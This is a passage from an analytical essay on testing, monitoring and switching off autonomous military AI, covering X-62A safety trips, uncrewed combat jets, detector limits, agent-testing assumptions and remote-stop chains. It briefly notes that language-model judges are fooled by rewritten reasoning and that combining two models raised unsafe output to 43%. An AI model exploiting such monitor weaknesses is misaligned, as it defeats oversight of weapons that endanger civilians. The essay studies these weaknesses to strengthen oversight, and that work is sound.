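The problem also suits the method unusually well. Terrain stays as mapped, an enemy cannot change it even if they can jam a satellite signal, and the same manoeuvre works nearly every time.

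### Learned software in the X-62A

The Air Force and DARPA gave learned software control of the X-62A aircraft in late 2022. It made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 (Defense News, 2024). The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). In dogfights, the X-62A and a crewed F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour.

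An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the team could fly an AI agent, update it and fly the new version within hours. Such rapid changes were acceptable because of the aircraft's "safety trips", which The Air Current says engineers proved in the late 1990s and left unchanged for the AI flights. The trips monitor over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test school's chief test pilot, called the AI agents "completely unproven robots", yet rated every flight as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than ordinary flying in an F-16. The rules for breaking off a fight included a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, according to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*.

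Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use their own switch during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but the automatic trips are separate from the switch and may still have fired. The flights also provide little evidence of reliability. Even 21 flights without a failure on identical software would rule out only failure rates above about 13%, and this software kept changing.

Officials declined to tell Defense News how often the AI beat the human pilot. DARPA's programme manager, Ryan Hefron, said the purpose was to show that "we can safely test these AI agents". The flights showed this for an aircraft with two pilots on board and a safety system more than twenty years old. They provide almost no public evidence about how well the software fights or whether it would attack the right aircraft.

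Later work has started to monitor the software itself. In a missile-evasion project on the X-62A, Lockheed Martin trained an agent on billions of simulated missions and tested algorithms that track how closely its behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation (The Aviationist, 2026). A growing gap between the two would be a useful warning even if the aircraft were nowhere near a limit.

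### AI-flown combat aircraft in 2025 and 2026

The safety pilot is now disappearing, though one recent programme still has one. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced flights of a modified standard F-16 in which the pilot can flip a switch between human and AI control. But the Air Force is also developing uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside its fighters, and wants 500 autonomous aircraft by 2032, as Stassis (2026) reports in *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*.

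Tests of these jets have moved quickly. Anduril's YFQ-44A first flew in October 2025, semi-autonomously (Losey, 2025, *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests*). By February 2026 it could switch between two companies' AI programs in mid-air, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026). In October, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) described a fighter pilot giving one of the jets high-level directives from the air. On 26 October two of them carried out coordinated air-combat manoeuvres over Nevada (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026, *FQ-44A Fury*), including tactics against aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). The US Navy has also flown a BQM-177A on what NAVAIR (2026) calls its first fully autonomous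 mission beyond the remote operator's sight.

The most instructive event was the crash of a rival jet, the YFQ-42A, shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. The company's president, David Alexander, told Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, that its standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties on slower drones. The YFQ-42A needed a new autopilot that could handle hard turns without overstressing the airframe, and the new one had made about 43 flights.

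The autopilot is supposed to hold the aircraft within its limits, whatever the mission software requests. Runtime assurance requires showing that this layer is safe, rather than the learned controller above it, but here the autopilot was new and, in Alexander's account, "really complicated". Forty-three flights without a failure would have ruled out only failure rates above about 7% per flight. An old, simple monitor provides good evidence of safety, but a high-performance aircraft may not be able to use one. On the X-62A, a pilot could have taken over. An uncrewed jet depends on its own backup or on a remote command, which needs a working link.

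The Air Force relies on people to control weapons. The U.S. Air Force's *Test phase* (2026) gives 10 July 2026 as the date when a YFQ-44A fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that such aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a human operator decides whether to release one. The aircraft can carry out the rest of the firing sequence by itself, within limits that the pilot sets. There is a good technical reason why no one has yet proposed leaving the firing decision on these jets to an automatic monitor.

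### No instrument measures who is a civilian

Every success described so far involved limits on quantities that instruments measure, such as altitude, speed and distance from a border. Even for limits of this kind, the Department of Defense considers it a significant challenge to define a safety boundary with many dimensions and check it in real time.

Researchers are extending the method to a vehicle's whole mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing filters deal mostly with the vehicle's own safety, such as avoiding collisions. Its framework checks whether a high-level command would still let a car complete its checkpoints, keep out of restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget. The Air Force Test Center reports similar work with the X-62A on rules that keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by the user. A drone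 could use such a filter to reject an order that would leave it without fuel to return. These checks are still limited to what a computer can calculate from a map and a few gauges.

A monitor that protects civilians would need a function $h$ that falls to zero as the weapon gets closer to attacking one. No one can write this function because there is no formula for identifying a civilian, which is also why proof fails. A second learned recogniser could replace $h$, but the monitor would then no longer be the simple, checked component that made the method trustworthy. Monitoring for escalation has the same problem, because escalation depends on what an adversary believes.

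The override is mechanically easier here than for the boat, because a drone that has not yet fired can nearly always hold fire, and this requires no braking distance. Holding fire still carries risk, since the people being defended may die if a Patriot battery holds fire against a real missile. Once an unguided shell has left the barrel, no backup action is possible, so the monitor has to identify the target correctly before the shot.

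Monitoring AI agents that plan operations raises a similar problem. A monitor can easily block an agent from using a forbidden tool, but distinguishing a sound plan from a disastrous one is hard. The visible reasoning of language models might help, but it is becoming less reliable for monitoring.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A less ambitious monitor could look for signs that the recogniser is receiving inputs unlike its training data (out-of-distribution detection), without recognising civilians itself. When it finds such signs, it could hold fire or call an operator. The Defense Innovation Board wanted systems that could do this.

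A typical detector gives each image a score for strangeness. The score may be high because the recogniser assigns its label low confidence, or because the network's internal numbers for the image are far from those for its training images. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Testers set the threshold using familiar images, since they have plenty of those, and have to accept some false alarms.

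On video, even a low false-alarm rate produces frequent false alarms. At ten frames a second, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of familiar frames produces six false alarms a minute. Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms but also lets more unfamiliar frames through. Suppose, for illustration, that the scores of familiar frames follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of mildly unfamiliar frames, perhaps of tanks under light snow, have the same spread but a mean of 2, and those of very unfamiliar frames have a mean of 5.

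| Familiar frames flagged | False alarms | Mildly unfamiliar frames caught | Very unfamiliar frames caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 a minute | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 6 a minute | 37% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 36,000 | 1 an hour | 2% | 83% |

An operator could tolerate one false alarm an hour. At that setting the detector would flag most of the very strange frames but miss almost all of the mildly strange ones. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so false alarms would come in bursts, and averaging over several frames would help less than if the frames were independent.

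Better detectors can improve these numbers, but only up to a point. Let $a$ be the share of familiar inputs that a detector flags and $m$ the share of unfamiliar inputs that it misses. Let $D$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two kinds of input give to any one set of images. The detector's alarms are one such set, with probability $a$ for familiar inputs and $1-m$ for unfamiliar ones. So $(1-m) - a \le D$, or

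$$a + m \ge 1 - D.$$

For the mildly unfamiliar frames above, $D$ is about 0.68, so no rule based on that score can bring the sum of the two error rates below 32%. A better score could separate the frames further. But if a bus and a missile launcher look identical under the same tarpaulin, $D$ is zero and no detector can do better than guessing.

To get close to this limit, designers would need to know what the unfamiliar inputs look like, and by definition they mostly don't. A detector tuned on snow and fog may be useless against a new kind of decoy, and designers can't guarantee good performance on every unfamiliar input without assuming something about what those inputs will be. An enemy who captures a drone can also test disguises until the detector scores one as ordinary.

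A system can also be right about something unfamiliar. A drone might raise an alarm over a freshly painted tank that it would have identified correctly. Failing to flag a real error is worse, and this can happen when a farmer's pickup looks just like a fighter's, because nothing about it is unfamiliar.

### Confidence scores and conformal prediction

A recogniser's confidence could provide another warning if it were reliable. Engineers call a recogniser calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%, and likewise at other levels. Networks are often overconfident, and a common remedy is to scale down their scores until confidence matches accuracy on labelled images not used in training.

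This corrects the scores only for conditions like those in that set. The overconfident Air Force recogniser, for instance, had moved to a different sensor. A change in the mix of vehicles can also make the scores wrong, even if every image looks familiar. Suppose a recogniser is perfectly calibrated where half the vehicles are hostile. A confidence of 90% then means odds of nine to one that a vehicle is hostile. On a road where only 1 vehicle in 100 is hostile, the same image gives odds of 9 to 99, so the vehicle has about an 8% chance of being hostile, although the screen would still show 90%.

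Conformal prediction guarantees a limit on how often a recogniser misses the right label, without assuming anything about how the network works. The recogniser gives a set of possible labels instead of a single label. Testers take $n$ labelled images not used in training and record how badly the network's scores fit the right label for each. If $n = 999$ and the set may miss the right label at most 5% of the time, they use the 950th smallest of these values as a threshold. For a new image, the set includes every label whose value is at or below the threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the 999, the value for its right label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The set therefore includes the right label at least 95% of the time.

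A weapon could then fire only when the list contains "tank" and nothing else. An ambiguous image would produce a longer list, such as "tank, bus", and the weapon would not fire.

But the 95% is an average over all vehicles. If a road has 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them tanks, the guarantee allows 500 lists that omit the right label. In the worst case, all 500 could be lists for civilian vehicles that contain only "tank". Even if the weapon also correctly identified every real tank, 500 of its 600 attacks would be wrong. The system could also fail on every ambulance and still meet the guarantee, as long as ambulances were rare.

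Testers can fix part of this by setting a separate threshold for each kind of vehicle. They could then guarantee that at most 1 ambulance in 1,000 gets a list without "ambulance" on it, but they would need at least 999 independently collected, labelled images of ambulances to set a useful threshold that strict. With fewer, the method has to put "ambulance" on every list, so the weapon never fires. The images also have to match the conditions in which the weapon will encounter ambulances, and an army usually has to collect them before it knows where the war will be.

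## Whether test results still hold after a system is fielded

A test result describes one version of a system in one set of conditions. Some evidence from before a war still holds during the war, so the third premise of the infeasibility argument, that such evidence does not carry over, is too broad. A drone boat that needs 110 metres to stop in trials will need about 110 metres in a war if its load and the sea are the same. But the error rate of its target recogniser could change in an afternoon once the enemy starts disguising its ships.

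Test results can become outdated when a system is used in a new season or place, or when an enemy adapts. They can also become outdated when the system itself changes through an update, retraining, or the memory that some AI agents build up in use. Even if every part stays the same, the combination can be new because someone has connected the system to other systems or given it to a different crew.

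### Drones and jammers in Ukraine

In Ukraine, battlefield conditions change within weeks. Many drones failed to reach their targets because Russian jamming cut their signal. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes machine vision as Ukraine's answer to this problem. The drone stores an image of the target and follows it even if the target moves. Russia and Ukraine have both put more effort into such drones since at least mid-2023.

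Long-range drones have a similar problem with satellite navigation, which electronic warfare can degrade or fake. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) describes a workaround in which the drone's camera scans roads, rivers and the shape of the land, and software compares them with satellite images loaded before the flight. Near the target, the onboard computer takes over from manual guidance.

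Each of these fixes for jamming makes the drone depend on something else. A drone that can finish its approach without a radio signal needs the target to stay recognizable. A drone that navigates by landmarks needs its stored pictures to match the ground, which snow, floods and shelling can change. Good test results against jamming are therefore weak evidence of how a drone will perform against smoke or decoys.

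Sometimes a third party changes the conditions a system depends on. Russian developers began fitting drones with Starlink satellite terminals on a large scale, which extended their range, and Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukrainian supply lines in January 2026. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, SpaceX blocked Starlink for Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February, and the attacks soon suffered. A measurement of the drones' range from January would have been wrong in February, although nobody had altered the drones.

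The Kyiv Independent describes the war in Ukraine as a contest to learn fastest, in which new drones prompt countermeasures, which in turn prompt changes to the drones. Two analysts quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* say drones go from prototype to the front line in weeks.

A cycle this short limits how strong the evidence can be. If there are six weeks between changes and testers run ten trials a day without a failure, the $3/n$ rule lets them claim a failure rate no higher than about 1 in 140, but the next change would make that result out of date the same day. If they stop after two weeks so that soldiers can use the drone for the remaining month, they can claim only about 1 in 47. A failure rate of 2% may be tolerable for a drone hunting tanks on an empty stretch of front, especially if the enemy can jam every alternative,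 but it would be far too high over a town.

Published accounts of this cycle deal mostly with radio links and navigation, and give little direct evidence of how fast a recogniser's accuracy falls once an enemy has studied it. Evidence from Ukraine therefore strongly supports the third premise for jamming, but for machine vision the premise rests mostly on reasonable inference.

### Updates, retraining and memory

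Militaries usually respond to a countermeasure with new software, which is a second reason earlier tests go out of date. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that Russia has integrated AI most successfully in companies with both civilian and military customers, and that these companies continuously retrain their models. In 2024, the US Navy updated the Aegis combat software on warships while they were at sea. In *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt, Guertin and Robert argue from cases like this that the Pentagon can now field software faster than it can test it.

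When programmers change one part of an ordinary program, testers can often argue that the other parts still work. They cannot argue this for a retrained neural network, because retraining may change every weight. Suppose a recogniser gets 400 of 10,000 stored images wrong, and engineers retrain it, which fixes 250 of those errors but introduces 150 new ones. Accuracy rises from 96% to 97%, but if most of the new errors are on images of ambulances, the new version may well be more dangerous. Testers can catch this with little effort by rerunning the stored images after every update, provided that they check which answers changed and not just the average.

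An AI agent can change without an update. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that maintains a shared picture of the sea around a group of warships. It draws on radar, aircraft, submarine sensors and allied reports, and chooses which of them to query. When the watch changes, the next officer inherits the picture. The agent's memory holds both observations and its own inferences, without marking which is which.

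Suppose that on Monday the agent infers that a silent contact is a fishing boat. By Wednesday several officers are relying on that label, and none of them can tell that it was inferred without anyone seeing a net. The label also influences where the agent looks next. But the software's version number hasn't changed, so nothing prompts a retest. Wiping the agent's memory would restore the system that testers approved, but it would also remove the continuity between watches that the agent was meant to provide.

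### Eight assumptions behind military testing

Richard and colleagues examined how much confidence current test methods can justify in AI agents used for command and control, meaning a commander's direction of forces. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched a program for such agents, called Agent Network. Its agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. In its announcement, the Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

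The researchers screened 26 documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. They then identified eight assumptions about the system under test that the methods rely on, and sorted them into four groups. In their view, AI agents weaken all eight assumptions.

| Group | What testers assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
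|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | It devises new actions in pursuit of a goal |
| Specifiability | They can list the inputs in advance | It chooses its own sources |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and platforms is fixed | The set grows after approval |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | Early variation affects every later step |
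| Stability | Evidence stays current until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour with no declared change |
| Stability | The objective stays the same | It reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Each agent works from what other agents write |
| Supervisability | An operator can understand the system and stop it in time | It is opaque, fast and changing |

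Another of their scenarios shows how the first assumption fails. An agent that allocates forces proposes two changes. One moves a maintenance unit to a different support area. The other reassigns the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both reassign a single unit, so a tester who puts them in one class and samples one case might check only the harmless move.

The fourth assumption is less likely to hold for long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete 50 steps without a mistake about 61% of the time. Real errors are not independent, because each step starts from the result of the one before. An early mistake may ruin everything after it, or a later step may repair it. Testers therefore can't calculate the success rate from the accuracy of single steps and have to run the whole task many times.

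Composability failures are harder to find because every part can pass its own test. In a planning scenario, one agent delegates supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three others, and each returns a plan that is sound on its own. But the supply and strike plans may be based on different locations for the same brigade on Thursday, and the contradiction appears only when the first agent combines them. Staff officers would probably have noticed it in the conversations that the agents have replaced.

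In an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, which Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker got unsafe output less than 3% of the time when using either of two AI models alone, but 43% of the time when combining them. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 also came from a combination of faults.

Testing needs grow quickly with the number of connected systems. Ten systems form 45 pairs. If each system is updated once a month, and each update means rechecking the nine pairs that include that system, testers have 90 pair checks to do every month before they test any group of three. Schmidt and colleagues give a real example from Project Overmatch, a Navy networking programme, in which an update reached the fleet quickly over the air but checking that it worked with everything else was slow and complicated. Add-on software may create a similar testing problem in Ukraine. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future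 Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes standalone AI modules for target recognition and navigation that manufacturers can fit to various drones. A module tested on one drone may be used with a different camera on another.

Richard and colleagues inferred these weaknesses from the properties of agents and from published descriptions of test methods. They ran no trials, and classified programmes may be more advanced than the public documents indicate. Their evidence shows that the argument connecting test results to behaviour in the field is missing, but not that the agents fail.

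### What testers could still claim

The public record does not support a broad claim such as "this agent plans safely", and Richard and colleagues propose ten narrower claims in its place. Three concern specification: the agent has a bounded role, testers can recognise a bad plan from its steps even when the final answer looks fine, and software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they happen. Another three concern stability: telling a real change in behaviour from noise, tracing the change to its cause, and getting corrections to every part of the system in time. For the last four, which concern groups of agents, testers would have to show that evidence about the parts still holds for the whole, observe what the agents pass to one another, trace errors to their source, and detect behaviour that emerges only in the group.

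The rule-checking claim is the most practical. A small program placed where the agent issues its orders could stop the agent from moving any unit on screening duty without a commander's authorisation, whatever the agent's reasons. Like the proved gate on a weapon's firing signal, it can enforce only rules that software can check, such as "never move a screening unit without authorisation", and not goals such as "protect the main attack".

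Methods for judging an agent by its steps are less mature. An agent may produce far more steps than people can read, so developers use other language models as judges. In the first benchmark of such judges with expert labels, none did well on every kind of task. They are also easy to mislead. Rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues consider these judges better suited to exploration and triage than to certification.

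The reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs of the same system. Testers who haven't measured that variation can't know whether a change has made a group of agents better or worse.

Richard and colleagues think that assurance cases could support claims about a bounded mission, correct steps, enforceable rules and measured variation, if the methods mature. But many of the methods exist only in preprints, and nobody has validated them in command and control.

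None of the ten claims covers human supervision, which the researchers call the largest gap. They identified supervision as an assumption under strain but did not assess whether it can be recovered, partly because that would take experiments with human operators. They do explain why the approval rate is a misleading measure of supervision. Officers approve more recommendations when a system gets better, but also when they have stopped checking, so a 99% approval rate could mean either. The researchers therefore recommend recording rejections and the reasons for them.

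### Not reliable enough, or not predictable enough

Someone still has to decide whether to use the system when the evidence is this incomplete. Anthropic stated in 2026 that frontier AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon would not let a supplier set limits on lawful military uses, and the two are now in court over vendor control. According to NPR, Defense Secretary Hegseth said in a January speech at SpaceX that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

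Hegseth concedes that the systems are imperfect, and his argument may be right for some of them. An army that refuses AI guidance while its opponent jams every radio link will lose drones, and perhaps people. But his argument compares two risks, and the Pentagon can't estimate the risk from its own systems without knowing how often they fail and how badly, so the argument supports testing faster more than it supports testing less.

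Anthropic's claim is about how reliable frontier AI is now, so better models could make it false. It also applies less to a small network that only recognises radar antennas than to a general-purpose language model. The International Committee of the Red Cross has a more durable objection. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

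A more reliable system can be less predictable. Suppose one drone attacks the wrong vehicle 2% of the time, in every season and against every enemy. It isn't very reliable, but a commander knows what to expect and can keep it away from towns. Another drone is wrong 0.1% of the time until the enemy discovers a trick that fools it, and half the time after that. Its error rate in tests is 20 times lower, but no commander can foresee how it will perform next month. The law requires commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians, which they can hardly do without a sound basis for estimating it.

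It is hard to decide how much unpredictability a prohibition should allow. A strict reading would cover nearly every learned recogniser that faces an active enemy, including those in drones that Ukraine relies on, while a loose reading would let a manufacturer pass by showing good average results. States could try to agree on a test, such as requiring the failure rate to stay below a stated limit after a skilled red team has spent three months trying to raise it. They would then have to agree on the limit and on who checks.

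After nearly two years of unofficial talks, American, Chinese, European and Indian experts reached a more cautious position than the Pentagon's. According to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), they want states to follow the precautionary principle until they have more experience with military AI. This means being cautious, pausing and reviewing when a system's effects are unknown or disputed. They also want a new search for hazards before a system moves to a new operational context, or when its environment changes significantly. The agreement binds no government, but it shows that concern about retesting extends beyond the West.

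### Keeping the evidence current

Test evidence eventually goes out of date, but testers can limit the damage this causes, notice it sooner, and replace the evidence. The third premise then depends on whether they can renew the evidence as fast as it goes out of date.

Fielding a system in stages limits the damage if it fails more often in war than in trials. Suppose a drone's trials supported a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but in war it attacks the wrong target 1 time in 100. If the army issues enough drones for 50,000 attacks at once, it should expect about 500 wrong ones. If it starts with a stage of 500 attacks and pauses at the second wrong one, it has a 96% chance of pausing during that stage. The same rule has a 9% chance of pausing a drone that does fail only once in 1,000 attacks, which commanders may find acceptable.

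The rule works only if the army learns which attacks were wrong. A car maker can inspect a crashed car, but an attack drone destroys its own camera, and jamming may cut off the video before impact. Even after a cruise missile strike on a school, the public waited months for findings. Monitoring in service therefore needs people to check what the weapon hit as well as software to log what it did.

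For AI agents, Richard and colleagues also describe monitoring with a "frozen twin", a copy of the system exactly as testers approved it, including its original memory. Engineers periodically give the twin a sample of live inputs and compare its answers with those of the fielded agent. Suppose two runs of the twin disagree on 10% of inputs because of ordinary variation, and the fielded agent disagrees with the twin on 12%. With 1,000 inputs in each comparison, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time, but with 10,000 it almost never would.

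If a fielded agent's priorities really have changed since testing, engineers still need to find out why. The agent may have responded to new intelligence, as it should, or it may have misread the commander's intent, and the new priorities could look exactly the same in both cases. To tell the two apart, engineers would have to trace which memories and sources the agent used, but existing systems seldom keep the necessary records.

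Retesting after updates is simpler because everyone knows when the change happened, and the main problem is the number of retests. Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing from medical regulation, where a manufacturer can get a limited range of changes approved in advance. An armed force might let engineers retrain a recogniser on new pictures of snow, as long as it still passes all the stored tests, but require new field trials if they change the camera.

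An expiry date on test results helps deal with changes that nobody announces. A test report might lapse after 90 days, or earlier if the enemy introduces a new decoy or the unit moves to another region. Someone has to be responsible for deciding what happens then, and few commanders would ground their drones mid-battle because a report had lapsed. A lapse could instead narrow the permitted use, for example by requiring an operator to confirm every target until new results arrive. This is easier to enforce than a ban, though it assumes a working radio link and an operator who can tell which targets are valid.

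The main unsolved problem is deciding how much an agent's behaviour may change before somebody has to retest it, roll it back or withdraw it. Richard and colleagues found no established answer. The need to keep testing after deployment is less controversial, even among vendors. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, calls a single check before deployment "dangerously insufficient" and wants continual retesting that uses data from operations and exercises. He is probably right, although he has a commercial interest in more testing because he works for Scale AI, which builds AI evaluations.

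### Who would do the testing

Continual retesting needs more testers, and the Pentagon has been cutting them. In May 2025, its independent operational test office was ordered to cut staff and any function that the law did not require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. Posts in its air warfare section fell from 14 to 6. The report also shows that the number of programmes under the office's oversight fell, for several reasons, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Even so, the office has nearly four programmes for every civilian post, compared with three before.

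Officers who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. They thought the cuts made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. They also worried that the armed services might use a faster acquisition route to avoid some operational tests. Staff in a shrinking office have reasons to stress the harm, but the fall in posts is on record. A work stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

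Supporters of the cuts argue that a leaner workforce forces innovation. Schmidt and colleagues report that Pentagon leaders hope analytics and automated testing will let fewer people do more testing. They object that these tools were still close to prototypes in 2025 and should be ready before testers are cut. Trustworthy tools can take a long time to develop. The F-35's combat simulator, for example, began operating only after manufacturers had built more than 1,000 of the aircraft. AI has since made writing software tests and proofs much less work, so Schmidt and colleagues may already be too pessimistic about automation. But AI can't stage field trials against a live opponent, which are the trials that reveal how an enemy adapts.

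An earlier GAO review, described in *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), found that the Pentagon's department-wide policies did not fully match leading practices such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly. GAO made 13 recommendations in response.

The office responsible for the AI guidelines, the Responsible AI Division, is even smaller. According to GAO's October 2026 report, its job was to speed up adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. By February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorized posts. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of work in a 2022 plan for putting the ethical principles into practice were unfinished. The council that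 coordinates this work across the Department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

In GAO's summer 2025 survey of ten AI projects, seven officials knew whether continuous monitoring would follow deployment, and all seven said it would. Six of the ten projects had identified risks in operational use.

Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) relays an Air Force complaint, made in the survey, that vendors' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. If a vendor retrains a model and the Air Force can't find out what changed, its testers can't tell which of their old results still apply, so they must either repeat every test or trust the vendor.

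GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both by email, but a GAO representative told NPR that the Pentagon had done neither by 22 October.

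## How a deployed weapon is switched off

When testing has missed a failure and no automatic monitor can measure it, a person has to stop the weapon. According to the fourth premise of the infeasibility argument, nobody can do this in time. The premise is largely wrong about the stop mechanism, which engineers can build and test to a high standard. It is much stronger about the earlier steps, in which a person has to notice that something is wrong and then get a message to the weapon.

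### Four kinds of stopping

"Switching off" can mean at least four things, and each leaves a different problem behind.

| Action | What ends | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement: an operator calls a drone off a truck | One attack | An armed drone, still flying |
| Deactivation: a mine's battery runs flat | The weapon's ability to act | The explosive |
| Self-destruction: a munition blows itself up | The munition | Damage to whatever was nearby |
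| Withdrawal from service: a supplier or a ministry shuts off a model | Everybody's use of the model | Units whose plans relied on it |

Commanders will usually prefer disengagement to deactivation because they keep the drone. But disengagement doesn't fix the fault. If a recogniser has begun to mistake buses for missile launchers, an operator can call the drone off one bus, but it will keep searching and may target another. The Pentagon's governable principle calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate", so a contractor could arguably satisfy it with a drone that breaks off attacks on command but can't be turned off.

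### The stopping chain

Stopping a weapon by remote command takes six steps. Somebody notices the fault and decides to act, a transmitter sends the command, and the weapon receives it, carries it out and reaches a safe state.

Take some invented figures for a drone that has developed a dangerous fault. The operator notices 95% of the time and, having noticed, decides soon enough 90% of the time. The radio link works 80% of the time, and the drone obeys 99% of the commands that reach it. If the steps are independent, and if stopping always leaves the drone safe, the chance of stopping it is

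$$0.95 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.99 \approx 0.68.$$

Nearly a third of the faults go unstopped, although no step fails more than one time in five.

Designers can improve this by having the drone stop itself whenever it loses the link. If that also works 99% of the time, the figure becomes

$$0.8 \times (0.95 \times 0.9 \times 0.99) + 0.2 \times 0.99 \approx 0.88.$$

This is better than having a perfect link without the rule. Even if the link never failed, the drone would stop about 85% of the time, because the operator would still have to notice the fault and decide to stop the drone. The automatic stop doesn't require the operator to do either.

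Nearly all of the remaining failures happen while the link is working, so a better stop mechanism barely helps. Raising its reliability from 99% to 99.9% would increase the overall success rate from 87.5% to 88.3%. If operators decided in time in 99% of cases instead of 90%, the rate would rise to 94%. Achieving this depends on training, staffing and screen design, and it is difficult to test because the test has to surprise the operators. Operators who believe their screens, as the Patriot crews of 2003 tended to, have no reason to stop the weapon.

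The steps aren't independent either. A jammer that cuts the link may also cause the fault, for example by corrupting the drone's position fix. If the link works in only half of the cases where the drone has a fault, remote commands alone stop it 42% of the time, and adding the lost-link rule raises that to 92%.

### What an enemy can do with a jammer

The rule lets an enemy disable the weapon by jamming its link. If jamming cuts off 80 of 100 attack drones, about 79 of those 80 will stop without the enemy having to shoot at them. The machine-vision drones in Ukraine, by contrast, carry on without a signal. An army that is losing most of its drones to jamming will be tempted to remove the rule, whatever the inspectors said about it in peacetime.

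There are compromises. A drone could wait before it stops, so that brief interruptions don't matter. But at 20 metres a second, a drone that waits 30 seconds covers 600 metres without supervision. It could also keep flying and lose only its ability to fire. The short program that controls the firing signal, described earlier as a gate, can enforce this if engineers replace its check for a stop command with a check for recent permission:

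$$t - t_{\text{last}} \le \tau.$$

Here $t$ is the current time, $t_{\text{last}}$ is the time of the last permission message and $\tau$ is how long permission lasts. The operator stops the weapon by no longer sending permission messages, so no stop command has to reach it.

A longer $\tau$ makes ordinary interference less likely to block the weapon, but it also delays a shutdown. Suppose that a station sends permission once a second, that each message has a 20% chance of getting lost, and that permission lasts ten seconds. Ten losses in a row have a probability of about 1 in 10 million, so on a half-hour flight the chance that ordinary interference blocks the weapon is below 1 in 5,000. (Hills and buildings cause longer gaps, so the real chance would be higher.) The weapon is also blocked after ten seconds of sustained jamming, or ten seconds after an operator stops sending permission, but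 a drone already diving at a bus could hit it in that time.

The messages also need codes that an enemy cannot forge or replay. Otherwise, an enemy could ground the whole force by forging a separate stop command, or keep a faulty drone armed by forging messages in the permission scheme.

Directive 3000.09's rule on terminating engagements requires a drone that can't reach an operator to break off only if it can't keep to its commander's limits. The rule doesn't require the drone to stop if it still calculates that it is within those limits.

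### Stopping standards with numbers in them

Some older weapons are subject to precise limits on how long they may keep working. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, covers anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, and the two mechanisms together must leave no more than 0.1% of activated mines functioning as mines after 120 days.

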